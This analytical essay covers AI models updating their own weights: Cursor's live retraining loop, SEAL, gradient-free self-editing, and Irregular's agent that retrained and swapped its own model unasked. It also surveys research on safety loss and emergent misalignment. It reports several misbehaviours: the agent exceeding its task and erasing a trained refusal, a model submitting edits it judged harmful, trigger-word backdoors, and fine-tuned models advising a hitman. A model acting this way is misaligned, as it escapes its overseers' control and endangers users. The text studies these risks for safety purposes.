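The evidence that Cursor kept this loop going through late 2026 is weak. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) dates the model's launch to 18 May. Cursor says it trained the model with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before and a new kind of text feedback that inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong. Neither Cursor's account of the training nor *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, mentions training on live users. But Cursor could have trained the model in simulation before release and on its users afterwards.

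On 7 August 2026, Cursor still stated on its product page for Composer, in the present tense, that it used real interactions to ship an improved checkpoint several times a day. This is the latest sign that the loop was running, but the sentence appears among short descriptions of the company's research posts and may be an unrevised summary of the March post.

Cursor removed Composer 2 and Composer 1.5, the model in the A/B test, from its documentation on 8 July, according to *Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to that documentation. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Moon (2026) puts the price at $60 billion in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor had promised to keep offering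 Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size, so there was still a product for the loop to train.

The loop was therefore running in March and may have been running in early August. Neither company appears to have announced that it ended, and there is no public confirmation that it continued after the purchase.

Cursor's users also continued to supply training data for slower model updates. The company says Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which recorded how people worked with code and agents. Users received the model trained on this data as a named release, as they would from most other developers.

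### Recommenders before it, frontier models beside it

Companies retrained products on their users long before they had language models. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or advertisements that a person sees, commonly learn from a continuing stream of clicks and views. Tab is similar because it learns from whether people accept its suggestions. A familiar weakness of recommenders is that people click on things they don't value, and Composer's reward has a similar weakness when users keep code they haven't checked. But a bad update has different consequences for Composer, because it writes new programs and can run commands, while a recommender usually selects from existing material.

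The large AI laboratories were divided on continual learning at the start of 2026. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that the problem might be less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models' inability to learn continually was a major obstacle. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

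The products did not go as far as predicted. According to Anthropic's documentation, each model name refers to fixed weights. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train adapters for its Gemini models, but the base model stays frozen. SpaceXAI, which had access to Cursor's data, moved from Grok 4.5 in July to Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes that model's improvement to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

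A new release every month or two can give customers some of the benefits of continual learning, because developers can train each model on how people used earlier ones. It also gives testers weeks to check each model, rather than the part of five hours that Cursor's loop allowed. None of these products is the solution Douglas predicted, although a laboratory may be doing more internally than it has announced.

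### Who improves the product

Cursor's staff designed the whole process and changed the reward when they disliked the results. Composer didn't decide to start an update, write its reward or approve its release, so it did not improve itself in the sense that most worried the people who wrote the ban. Drexler recommended a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which improvement is left to the manufacturer.

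The resemblance is weaker in timing, because a car manufacturer can study a new version for months, while Cursor's training and testing together took about five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each release, but at that speed nobody could examine one in depth. People controlled the design of the loop and stepped in when something visibly went wrong. The versions that asked too many questions had presumably passed the tests, since Cursor found the problem by monitoring the model's behaviour.

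Composer also influenced its own training data, though not by choice, because every example began with something the current version had done. As it asked more questions, it made fewer edits for users to judge, and its training moved in a direction nobody had chosen. The outside-decision reading requires people to decide what a system learns from. Cursor's staff decided that Composer would learn from its users, but what they reacted to depended on what the model did.

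On the fixed-weights reading, each version of Composer is acceptable while it is in service, because its weights stay the same until a new version replaces it. But that reading is meant to let people rely on the system they examined, and a customer who tests Composer on Monday may be using a different model on Tuesday. Cursor was also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would fit each customer better but multiply the number of models to test. The retraining conflicts less with the fixed-algorithm reading, since people wrote the learning rule, although the broken tool calls show that the rule can still produce results they didn't expect.

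A product's narrowness matters most for the capability ceiling. Tab easily meets this requirement, because it only suggests edits and its main measured gain was in withholding bad ones. Composer is also specialised, but its speciality is programming, which can be used to build almost any software, including AI. On a coding agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's own software and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's account gives no level at which Composer would be good enough for training to stop.

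The company also used what it learned from its users beyond the narrow product. Cursor describes Grok 4.5 as the first model it has built for more than software engineering, with uses in finance, law and data science. A limit on Composer alone would do little if the data it collected could train a more general successor.

Besides supplying data for Grok 4.5, the previous model helped build the environments in which it trained. Engineers specified problems and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environments. Cursor says some of these would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build, and lists this as one of the ways it used one model to speed up work on the next.

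## Models that write or order changes to their own weights

Composer contributed to its own retraining only through the behaviour that users reacted to. In three experiments from 2025 and 2026, a model played a larger part in its own updates. One model wrote its own training material. Another calculated new values for its weights without any training. In the third, an agent retrained and replaced the model it ran on, though nobody had asked it to train anything.

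### Writing the training data

Training a model on a document is not always a good way to teach it the facts the document contains. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn documents into better training material for itself. The model's output, which they call a self-edit, specifies the data for a weight update and, optionally, training settings such as the learning rate.

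Their method, SEAL, has two loops. For factual passages, one cycle goes like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate self-edits.
2. A program fine-tunes the model on the text in each candidate.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program treats the scores as rewards and trains the model to write self-edits like the successful ones.

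The fine-tuning in step 2 is the inner loop, which changes the information stored in the model about one passage. The whole cycle is the outer loop, which changes how the model prepares material for later passages. The outer loop is slow because every reward requires a fine-tuning run and a test.

After this training, the model's self-edits raised accuracy on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent when the model could not see the passage. They also worked better than training data that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote for the same purpose. The outer loop may explain this, since GPT-4.1 had not been trained to write texts that helped this model learn. In Acikgoz and colleagues' experiments, the model had no such training and wrote slightly less useful examples than a stronger model did.

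On a second task, learning from a few demonstrations, SEAL succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, according to El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025). That was better than both putting the demonstrations in the prompt and training on self-edits from a model that had not gone through the outer loop.

The researchers also found catastrophic forgetting. As the model applied new self-edits, its performance on earlier tasks fell considerably. The reward probably contributes to this because it measures only how well the updated model does on the current task, so a self-edit that damages performance on every other task can still earn the full reward. Adding questions about earlier passages would discourage such self-edits but would make the test even slower.

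How far SEAL departs from ordinary training depends on what the model is free to choose. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers new data or rewrites the software around the model. SEAL allows much less:

new weights = U(old weights, D, H)

The model writes the data, D, and the settings, H. The update operator, U, is ordinary fine-tuning and stays fixed. In the follow-up's outline of the method, the model fills in a template, so it doesn't choose the form of the self-edit.

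People also decide when SEAL updates. El Español reports that SEAL's designers hope for models that work out when and how to adapt, and that decide partway through an answer whether a self-edit is worthwhile.

### Editing weights without gradients

SEAL uses gradient descent to change the weights. In November 2026, two groups reported experiments that did not use it. Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to repair a far smaller model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the small model's weights and raised its score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, according to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated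 itself. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved in the work, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably make the repair only because its training had covered earlier experiments in which people made similar ones.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave the same kind of job to the model being edited. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Each session starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics and a program reports how many answers were right and how many ran out of tokens. A message then explains that the weights it will edit are its own. From there the model takes one action per turn:

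- It can run Python code that reads its weights and writes new values for them.
- It can answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited ones, or both.
- It can read its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while it processes a text.

A session allows 20 runs of the model and 200 runs of code, and lasts about three hours. The model that does the reasoning stays the same throughout. Its edits go into separate storage and affect only the test runs it requests.

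The Python session switches gradients off and blocks any code that runs an optimiser, loads a model or uses the network, so every new value has to come from a program the model wrote. Fan and colleagues also set the session to reject some shortcuts, such as an edit that only multiplies a whole matrix by one number, because that would act like a change in how randomly the model picks its words.

### The paired test and the direction

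To find out whether an edit helps, the model can request a paired test. The original and the edited weights answer the same problems with the same seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in each answer. For each problem, d is the share of answers the edited version gets right minus the share the original gets right. Over m problems,

gain = average of d

standard error = √[Σ(d − gain)² / m(m − 1)]

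Suppose both versions answer four problems twice each. The edited version gets one more answer right on two of the problems, so d is 0.5 for those and 0 for the other two. The average gain is 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 14 points, so an edit that does nothing could easily produce the same result. Matching seeds doesn't remove all the randomness, because the same weights can give different answers when run twice with the same seed. A single changed answer is therefore not evidence that the edit had an effect.

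In one of the early sessions, the diagnosis showed that 80.5 per cent of the answers ran out of tokens, while 96 per cent of the finished ones were correct. The model's code looked for a difference between the two kinds of answers in its hidden states. It first edited the late layers, where the difference was largest, and the tests showed that this mostly made things worse. Then it turned to layer 8. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled this to length 1. The result is a direction, u. For each of the two matrices through which the layer writes its output, the edit was

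new W = W − 0.05 uuᵀW

The product uuᵀW gives the part of the layer's output that points along u. The edit shrinks that part by 5 per cent and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if u is (1, 0) and the original output is (10, 4), the part along u is (10, 0), and the edited layer outputs (9.5, 4).

This edit did better in three paired tests, and the model submitted it. Fan and colleagues then tried it on 490 problems that had not been used in any session, with eight answers per problem and a higher limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. The gain narrowly passed the statistical test they had chosen in advance.

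### The gain of 6.6 points

The larger gain came from a second series of eight sessions with an extra check. Before the model submitted an edit, the program tested it on 256 practice problems that the session could not read or use. The model saw the result and then submitted or withdrew the edit.

| Session | Edit | Change on the reserved problems | Decision | Change on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
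| 1 | Raised a time-step bias by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | Subtracted 5 times a direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 | Changed the decay rate in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 6 | Changed the decay rate in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrew | – |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

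Session 8's edit took accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent by raising the time-step bias in Gated DeltaNet layers, rather than by weakening a direction. These layers make up three quarters of the model's layers, and their fast weights can fade as the model reads. According to the model's explanation, a higher bias makes them decay faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Session 2's edit has the same form as the layer 8 edit, but with a factor of 5 instead of 0.05. In the example above, it would turn (10, 4) into (−40, 4), reversing the direction and making it four times as strong.

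Nearly all of the gain comes from finishing more answers. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 per cent with the original weights to 26.1 per cent after session 8's edit. Accuracy on finished answers stayed at about 86 per cent (57.2 out of 66.4 for the original model and 63.8 out of 73.9 after the edit). It was also about 86 per cent after session 2's edit.

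That is still useful, because reasoning doesn't help a user who never gets an answer. But only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished ones had reached the token limit before they were complete. A higher limit would probably have let some of those finish without changing the weights, though it would have used more compute per answer.

The gain looks solid on these problems. The edited model got 439 answers right that the original missed and missed 182 that the original got right, a difference far too large for chance. Fan and colleagues also found seven problems that only the edited model had solved in both of two earlier runs, and none that only the original had. When they retried the seven with 16 new seeds, all of the edited model's successes held up.

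Fan and colleagues' larger claim, that the model "keeps getting better" from session to session, is much weaker. Every session starts from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2. Accuracy rises from 57.8 to 61.3 to 63.8 per cent if each submitted edit is counted as replacing the last, as they do. But the sessions differed only in a random seed, so they could have come in any order, and three results will be in rising order by chance one time in six. If session 8 had come first, a worse edit would have replaced the best one.

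The check on reserved problems did not reliably predict how well an edit would do in the final evaluation either. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both scored +2.5 on the check, but one proved almost worthless and the other was the best of the series. The check limited answers to 4,096 tokens and the final evaluation allowed four times as many, which may account for part of the difference.

Another fault kept a withdrawal from taking effect. In its first session, the 27B model decided to drop an edit to ten matrices and put the code to do so in its last message. The program did not run code in last messages, so the edit stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues counted the session as a withdrawal, which is fair in an experiment, but a product that automatically loaded stored edits would have put the rejected edit into service.

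### Smaller models and a damaged copy

The researchers gave the same task to three smaller Qwen3.5 models. The 2B model never made an edit. Nine in ten of its programs failed, and it wrote that it was a text model with no weights to change. The 4B model added noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the edited version solved nothing, while the original solved 40 to 50 per cent. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and vectors, and withdrew them all at the end.

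The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so its tests could not show any loss of accuracy. It wrote in its final message that the changes "made things worse or had no effect", but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero, and every answer was garbled text that ran to the token limit. The first series of sessions had no check between the model's decision and the submitted edit. A test on 20 ordinary problems would have caught a failure this large.

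Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite one's own weights emerges with scale. Their evidence is one complete session per model size at the common limit of 16,384 tokens, and at that limit the 27B model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded in later sessions at 4,096 tokens, where tests were faster and it could run more of them. The smaller models were not given sessions at that limit, though more tests might not have helped them, since the 4B model ignored the tests it ran.

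In the other experiment, the 27B model had to repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one of the copy's matrices with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's usual spread, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model knew only that some values were corrupt. After several failed attempts, it compared the largest weight with the median weight in each output matrix. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 times the median in any other. The model then wrote a rule that capped extreme weights at 15 times the median, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original.

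The model also applied its rule to 19 healthy matrices, which made the repair less effective. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55.0 per cent. The repair did carry over to tasks outside the session. On six sets of problems with images, the repaired copy scored 70.2 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent for the damaged copy and 84.3 per cent for the original.

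An intact model repaired a broken copy, so calling this self-repair goes too far. The damage was also conspicuous. Noise at 60 times the usual spread hardly affected the model's accuracy, so the researchers had to make it extreme before there was anything to fix. An operator with a clean checkpoint could restore all of the lost accuracy just by loading it. The experiment is better evidence that a model can find a fault among billions of numbers, which would also be useful to people who need to inspect models.

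As of 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication. The results come from one team, one family of models and mostly mathematics problems. The paper recommends that people evaluate every self-made model for safety and confirm it before use, but it measures only accuracy and whether answers finish, so readers can't tell whether session 8's edit changed how the model responds to a dangerous request.

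### An agent that replaced its own model

People asked for the update in both of these experiments, but not in a test that the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent assigned to routine maintenance of an application. The agent and the application ran on the same open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and alter.

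TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen models and that the application translated ordinary requests into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. The agent was told that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries, that it should make sure the assistant handled them, and that it had full access to the computer's command line.

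The agent fine-tuned the application's model on data about kelp and replaced the old version with the new one, although it could have changed the application's code instead. Because the agent and the application shared a model, this also replaced the model that would run future instances of the agent. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification" and uses the term only for cases in which nobody explicitly told the agent to train a model, update weights or deploy a replacement.

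It is debatable whether the agent misbehaved. Nobody had forbidden retraining, and fine-tuning was a sensible way to teach the model a language that Irregular had made up, since the original training data could not have included it. A human engineer might have considered the same solution, but most would know that replacing the model behind a product is a bigger decision than fixing a bug, and would ask first. The agent had permission to repair the application and acted as if that included replacing the model.

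The new model also contained data that nobody had meant to include. Irregular had planted six invented values in the material that the agent used for training: an API key (a password that lets one program use another), an email address, a home address and three other unique strings. The retrained model could reproduce the key and both addresses without access to the original data. An operator can restrict access to a file that contains a secret, or delete the file. But once the secret is in the weights of a model that serves customers, anyone who can query the model may be able to extract it, and deleting the file does not remove it from the model.

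In a related test, the agent's retraining also removed a refusal that Irregular had trained into the model.

These results show that an agent can retrain and replace its own model without being told to, but they do not show how often deployed agents do so. Irregular built the test environment and found that some conditions make the behaviour more likely. TechRadar reports that the company expects agents in real use to find similar workarounds on their own. This is a prediction from an AI security company, but the necessary components are common: a model whose weights the agent can access, training software, and a way to deploy a new version.

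Salib argues that an AI would avoid improving itself because doing so could put its goals at risk. That is little reassurance here, because an agent that treats retraining as another way to close a support request has nothing prompting it to consider that risk.

### How the experiments fare under the four readings

The three systems break different readings of the ban on self-improvement, and the most technically novel one is not the worst offender.

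| | Fixed weights | Fixed algorithm | Capability ceiling | Outside decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Breaks it | Mostly keeps it | No limit built in | Partly breaks it |
| Self-rewriting | Breaks it once an edit goes into service | Breaks it | Small gain in mathematics, other abilities unmeasured | Partly breaks it |
| Irregular's agent | Breaks it | Keeps it | Learned what the job needed, and secrets it didn't | Breaks it |

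SEAL mostly passes the fixed-algorithm test because people wrote the update operator. But the model has learned how to choose the operator's inputs, a skill nobody wrote down. Data usually determines most of what a model learns, so a fixed operator guarantees less than it appears to. On the outside-decision reading, SEAL's designers choose the task and when the model updates, while the model chooses the training data. The designers also hope for models that decide when to adapt, and such models would control the timing too.

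Self-rewriting doesn't fit the fixed-algorithm reading, since no human-written learning rule produces the new values. However, session 8's edit can be described in one sentence, so an inspector would know exactly what had changed, whereas a gradient step changes billions of weights by amounts that nobody can interpret one by one. Fan and colleagues point out that people can read edits like session 8's and undo them like any other change to a program.

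The paper confirms that the time-step edit has an effect but does not establish why it works. The explanation comes from the model that wrote the edit. The edit alters how quickly the model's fast weights fade while it reads, so the model changed part of the rule by which its own layers learn from a text, which goes beyond changing stored knowledge. Although the edit is a single number added in 48 places, it is close to what the defender of the known-algorithm design wanted to forbid.

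People started each of Fan and colleagues' sessions, set the goal and supplied the weights, but the model chose the edit and decided whether to submit it. Fan and colleagues advise that a person should confirm each new version. This would bring the process back within the outside-decision reading, provided that the person had a better basis for judging the edit than the model's own tests. After many attempts, some edit will look good by chance, so repeated testing needs stricter standards than a single trial.

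Irregular's agent used the most conventional method of the three. Fine-tuning is an algorithm that people designed and understand, so it passes the fixed-algorithm reading. The agent fails the outside-decision reading because it decided for itself whether to update, when, and on what data. Each model file was frozen in the narrow sense while it was in service. The agent made a new file and swapped it in, much as Cursor does with Composer every few hours. A rule that only forbids changing weights inside a running program would not cover this.

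### When a frozen model has training tools

An agent with training software can use that software to change the model it runs on, whereas the calculator in Arbital's warning doesn't change the brain of the person using it.

No part of the architecture of Irregular's agent learned in the way SEAL does. Without the command line, the same model would have kept answering questions about kelp wrongly. Command-line access made the model, software and server together a learning system, and its next version kept what it had learned. To determine whether such a system changes its own weights, a developer therefore has to examine everything the model can reach as well as the model itself.

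Removing the training software is not enough to stop a model from changing its own weights. Fan and colleagues blocked gradients and optimisers, and the model still changed its weights by writing numbers to a file. An agent that can install programs can also replace the missing software. Both methods require permission to write the weights that will run next, or at least someone willing to load them. An operator can withhold that permission by storing the approved weights file where the agent cannot alter it, and by having the server compare each model with a recorded fingerprint before loading it.

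Even researchers who expect the problem need to take care to get such restrictions right. In Fan and colleagues' first series of sessions, nothing stopped the model's code from reading other files on the machine, including the undamaged weights it was supposed to do without. They searched all 573 programs the models ran and found that none had opened those weights, although the 2B model had loaded part of the experiment's own software. They sealed off the sessions in the second series. Checking every program is feasible for nine sessions, but much less so for an agent that works all day.

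An agent whose weights are locked may still be able to get around the restriction by downloading another open model, training it, and giving it the work. The critic in the Arbital thread rejected the distinction between modifying oneself and building a successor, and for an agent with these tools, the only difference is which file it writes to. An operator who wants to prevent both has to control which models the agent can train and which ones it can use.

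## What happens to safety behaviour when weights keep changing

When Irregular's agent taught its model about kelp, the retraining also removed a refusal the company had trained into it. Researchers have seen this kind of side effect many times, including in models retrained for harmless reasons. A task-limited system has to refuse some requests, respect limits and admit what it doesn't know, and an update aimed at its task may change any of these behaviours.

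The same weights hold a model's skills and its refusals, and the loss for a new task usually contains no term for the refusals. For a small update, the effect on a refusal is roughly

change in log p(refusal) ≈ g · Δθ

Here Δθ is the list of changes to the weights, and g is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing, which points in the direction that makes a refusal more likely. As in attention, the dot product measures how well the two match. If it is negative, the model becomes less likely to refuse.

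If updates pointed in random directions, they would hardly affect refusals. In a model with a billion weights, a random update typically has about 0.003 per cent of the effect of an equally large update along g. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) compares a random-update model with published experiments and finds that they contradict it, because safety loss is common, fast and dependent on the task.

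### Harmless data and weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training a model on common, harmless datasets could weaken its safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful data did. By then, OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a customer could weaken its safeguards by accident.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B in which refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps. In another experiment, changing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights made its safety behaviour collapse, while changing a random 3 per cent had almost no effect.

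*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found a similar decline in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on mathematics problems, sentiment classification or code, and a larger one when the data included harmful examples. It treats the decline as catastrophic forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning to preserve refusals. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that benign fine-tuning also makes models less likely to abstain from answering when they should.

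### A model that sets its own exercises

People chose the training data in those experiments, but in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested systems that generate their own. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". Of the four routes to it that they studied (new weights, accumulated memory, new tools and a reorganised workflow), only new weights change the model itself.

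Shao and colleagues' main case of weight updates is Absolute Zero, in which one model invents coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code and rewards both correct solutions and problems that the model can learn from. They compared four models trained this way with the same models before training. The first three columns below give the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe answer, according to an AI judge. The last column gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

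| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Every score fell. On RedCode-Gen, the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. The smallest decline on HarmBench, 18 answers out of 400, could be chance on its own. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so its declines of 6 to 9 points are far too large to be chance. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

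All four models already gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of HarmBench's requests before they trained themselves, so it is hard to infer from them how a product with strong refusals would change. Two other systems support the finding. One, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger instruction-tuned model, also became less safe after training on model-generated planning tasks.

The other system, SEAgent, operates a computer by clicking and typing, and practises on tasks that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues gave it 140 risky situations before and after this training. The share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. With phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent, but with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, it fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent. Each category had only about 14 situations, so the overall figures are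 more reliable than those for individual categories.

Both systems became much better at their tasks. SEAgent's success rate in a code editor rose from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent, and the smaller Absolute Zero coding model improved from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent on a mathematics test. A developer who measured only task performance would have considered the training a success.

Shao and colleagues looked through Absolute Zero's self-generated problems and solutions and found nothing harmful. They then trained the original 7B coding model on the correct solutions, using ordinary fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5 to 52.25, while the self-trained version scored 63.5. They suggest that the pressure to optimise for the task is the main cause. If so, having people decide when a model trains and on what data, as the outside-decision reading requires, would not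 by itself preserve its refusals of harmful requests.

*SEABench* (2026) criticises the study for comparing agents before and after self-improvement without showing that self-improvement, rather than chance or some other cause, led to their failures. The fine-tuning experiment partly addresses this for Absolute Zero by separating the data from the training method, but there is no such control for SEAgent.

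Shao and colleagues then tried to repair the 7B base model by training it on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. Its HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5, and the repair raised it to 62.75, restoring 13 of the 18 lost answers. A gain of that size on 400 requests could be partly chance. They note that the repair required extra computing time and human supervision, but they give no coding or mathematics scores for the repaired model, so its effect on those tasks is unknown.

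### Losing refusals with the weights frozen

The largest fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured happened without any weight update. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise its experience from software tasks, and put the summaries in its prompt. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

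Reorganising the workflow had a similar effect. A program searched for the best way to combine several calls to one frozen model, and the workflow it selected generated three solutions and chose among them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the selection step favoured detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful. Agents also created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, but Shao and colleagues had no earlier version of those agents to compare them with, so this figure doesn't show a decline in safety.

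*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how memory made web and household agents less safe while their underlying model stayed fixed. If the ban is read as requiring only fixed weights, it would allow all of these agents, even though their behaviour changed as much as that of many retrained models.

Memory is easier to correct than weights, however. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent, and it still solved 60 per cent of 50 software problems. An operator can also read the notes or delete them. In a simulated customer-service job, the researchers traced the agent's sudden preference for refunds to an unreasonable refund that had earned it a high rating. No such log entry would explain a gradual decline over 200 gradient steps.

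### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A model can keep refusing harmful requests while its behaviour gets worse in other ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues found this in 2025 and published further experiments in *Nature* in 2026. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the 2026 paper, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

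The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

They trained other models for comparison:

- Models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not show the effect.
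- Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either if the user had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class.
- Models trained to accept harmful requests did accept them, but did not become broadly misaligned.

The second comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learned something about the intentions of the assistant in the examples and applied it elsewhere. The third comparison shows why a refusal test isn't enough. Models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing explicitly harmful requests, so they could pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in response to harmless requests.

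Training can also make the model misbehave only when a particular trigger word appears in the user's message. A tester who never used that word would see only normal behaviour.

Several kinds of data have this effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers such as 666, which another model had written after being told to be evil. Other researchers used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, was enough to cause misalignment.

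### Which models showed it, and whether stopping early helps

The rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues found the effect in about 20 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and 50 per cent with the later GPT-4.1, but it was nearly absent in weaker models. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

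Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings. They compared a version of each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, which separates emergent misalignment from the general damage that fine-tuning does. GPT-4o again showed emergent misalignment. Only two of the open models showed it in both training runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion weights and Qwen3 with 235 billion. Three showed it in one run, and seven in neither.

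Some researchers conclude that larger models are more susceptible to misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and thirteen training datasets. Size is therefore a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe to update. The paper also cautions against relying on a single misbehaviour rate, because two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. The increase in deception was particularly consistent across the models it studied.

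The more practical disagreement is about when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 of 40 in both runs. They couldn't obtain checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3 per cent of the usual value, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

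Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early would work. They found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights began to show more misalignment than the secure-code version at around step 40 of training, while its skill at the task kept improving after that. They also measured the probability that the model assigned to bad answers, which can reveal a shift before any bad answer appears. A checkpoint that Schreiber and Goldstein count as safe might already have shifted.

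Even if they are right, stopping early requires a misalignment test during every run. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3 was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a developer can't find the right step once and reuse it. Stopping early also depends on training coming to an end. A product that learns from its users every few hours starts each round with the weights from the previous one, and misalignment could build up over many short rounds. Schreiber and Goldstein tested only single runs.

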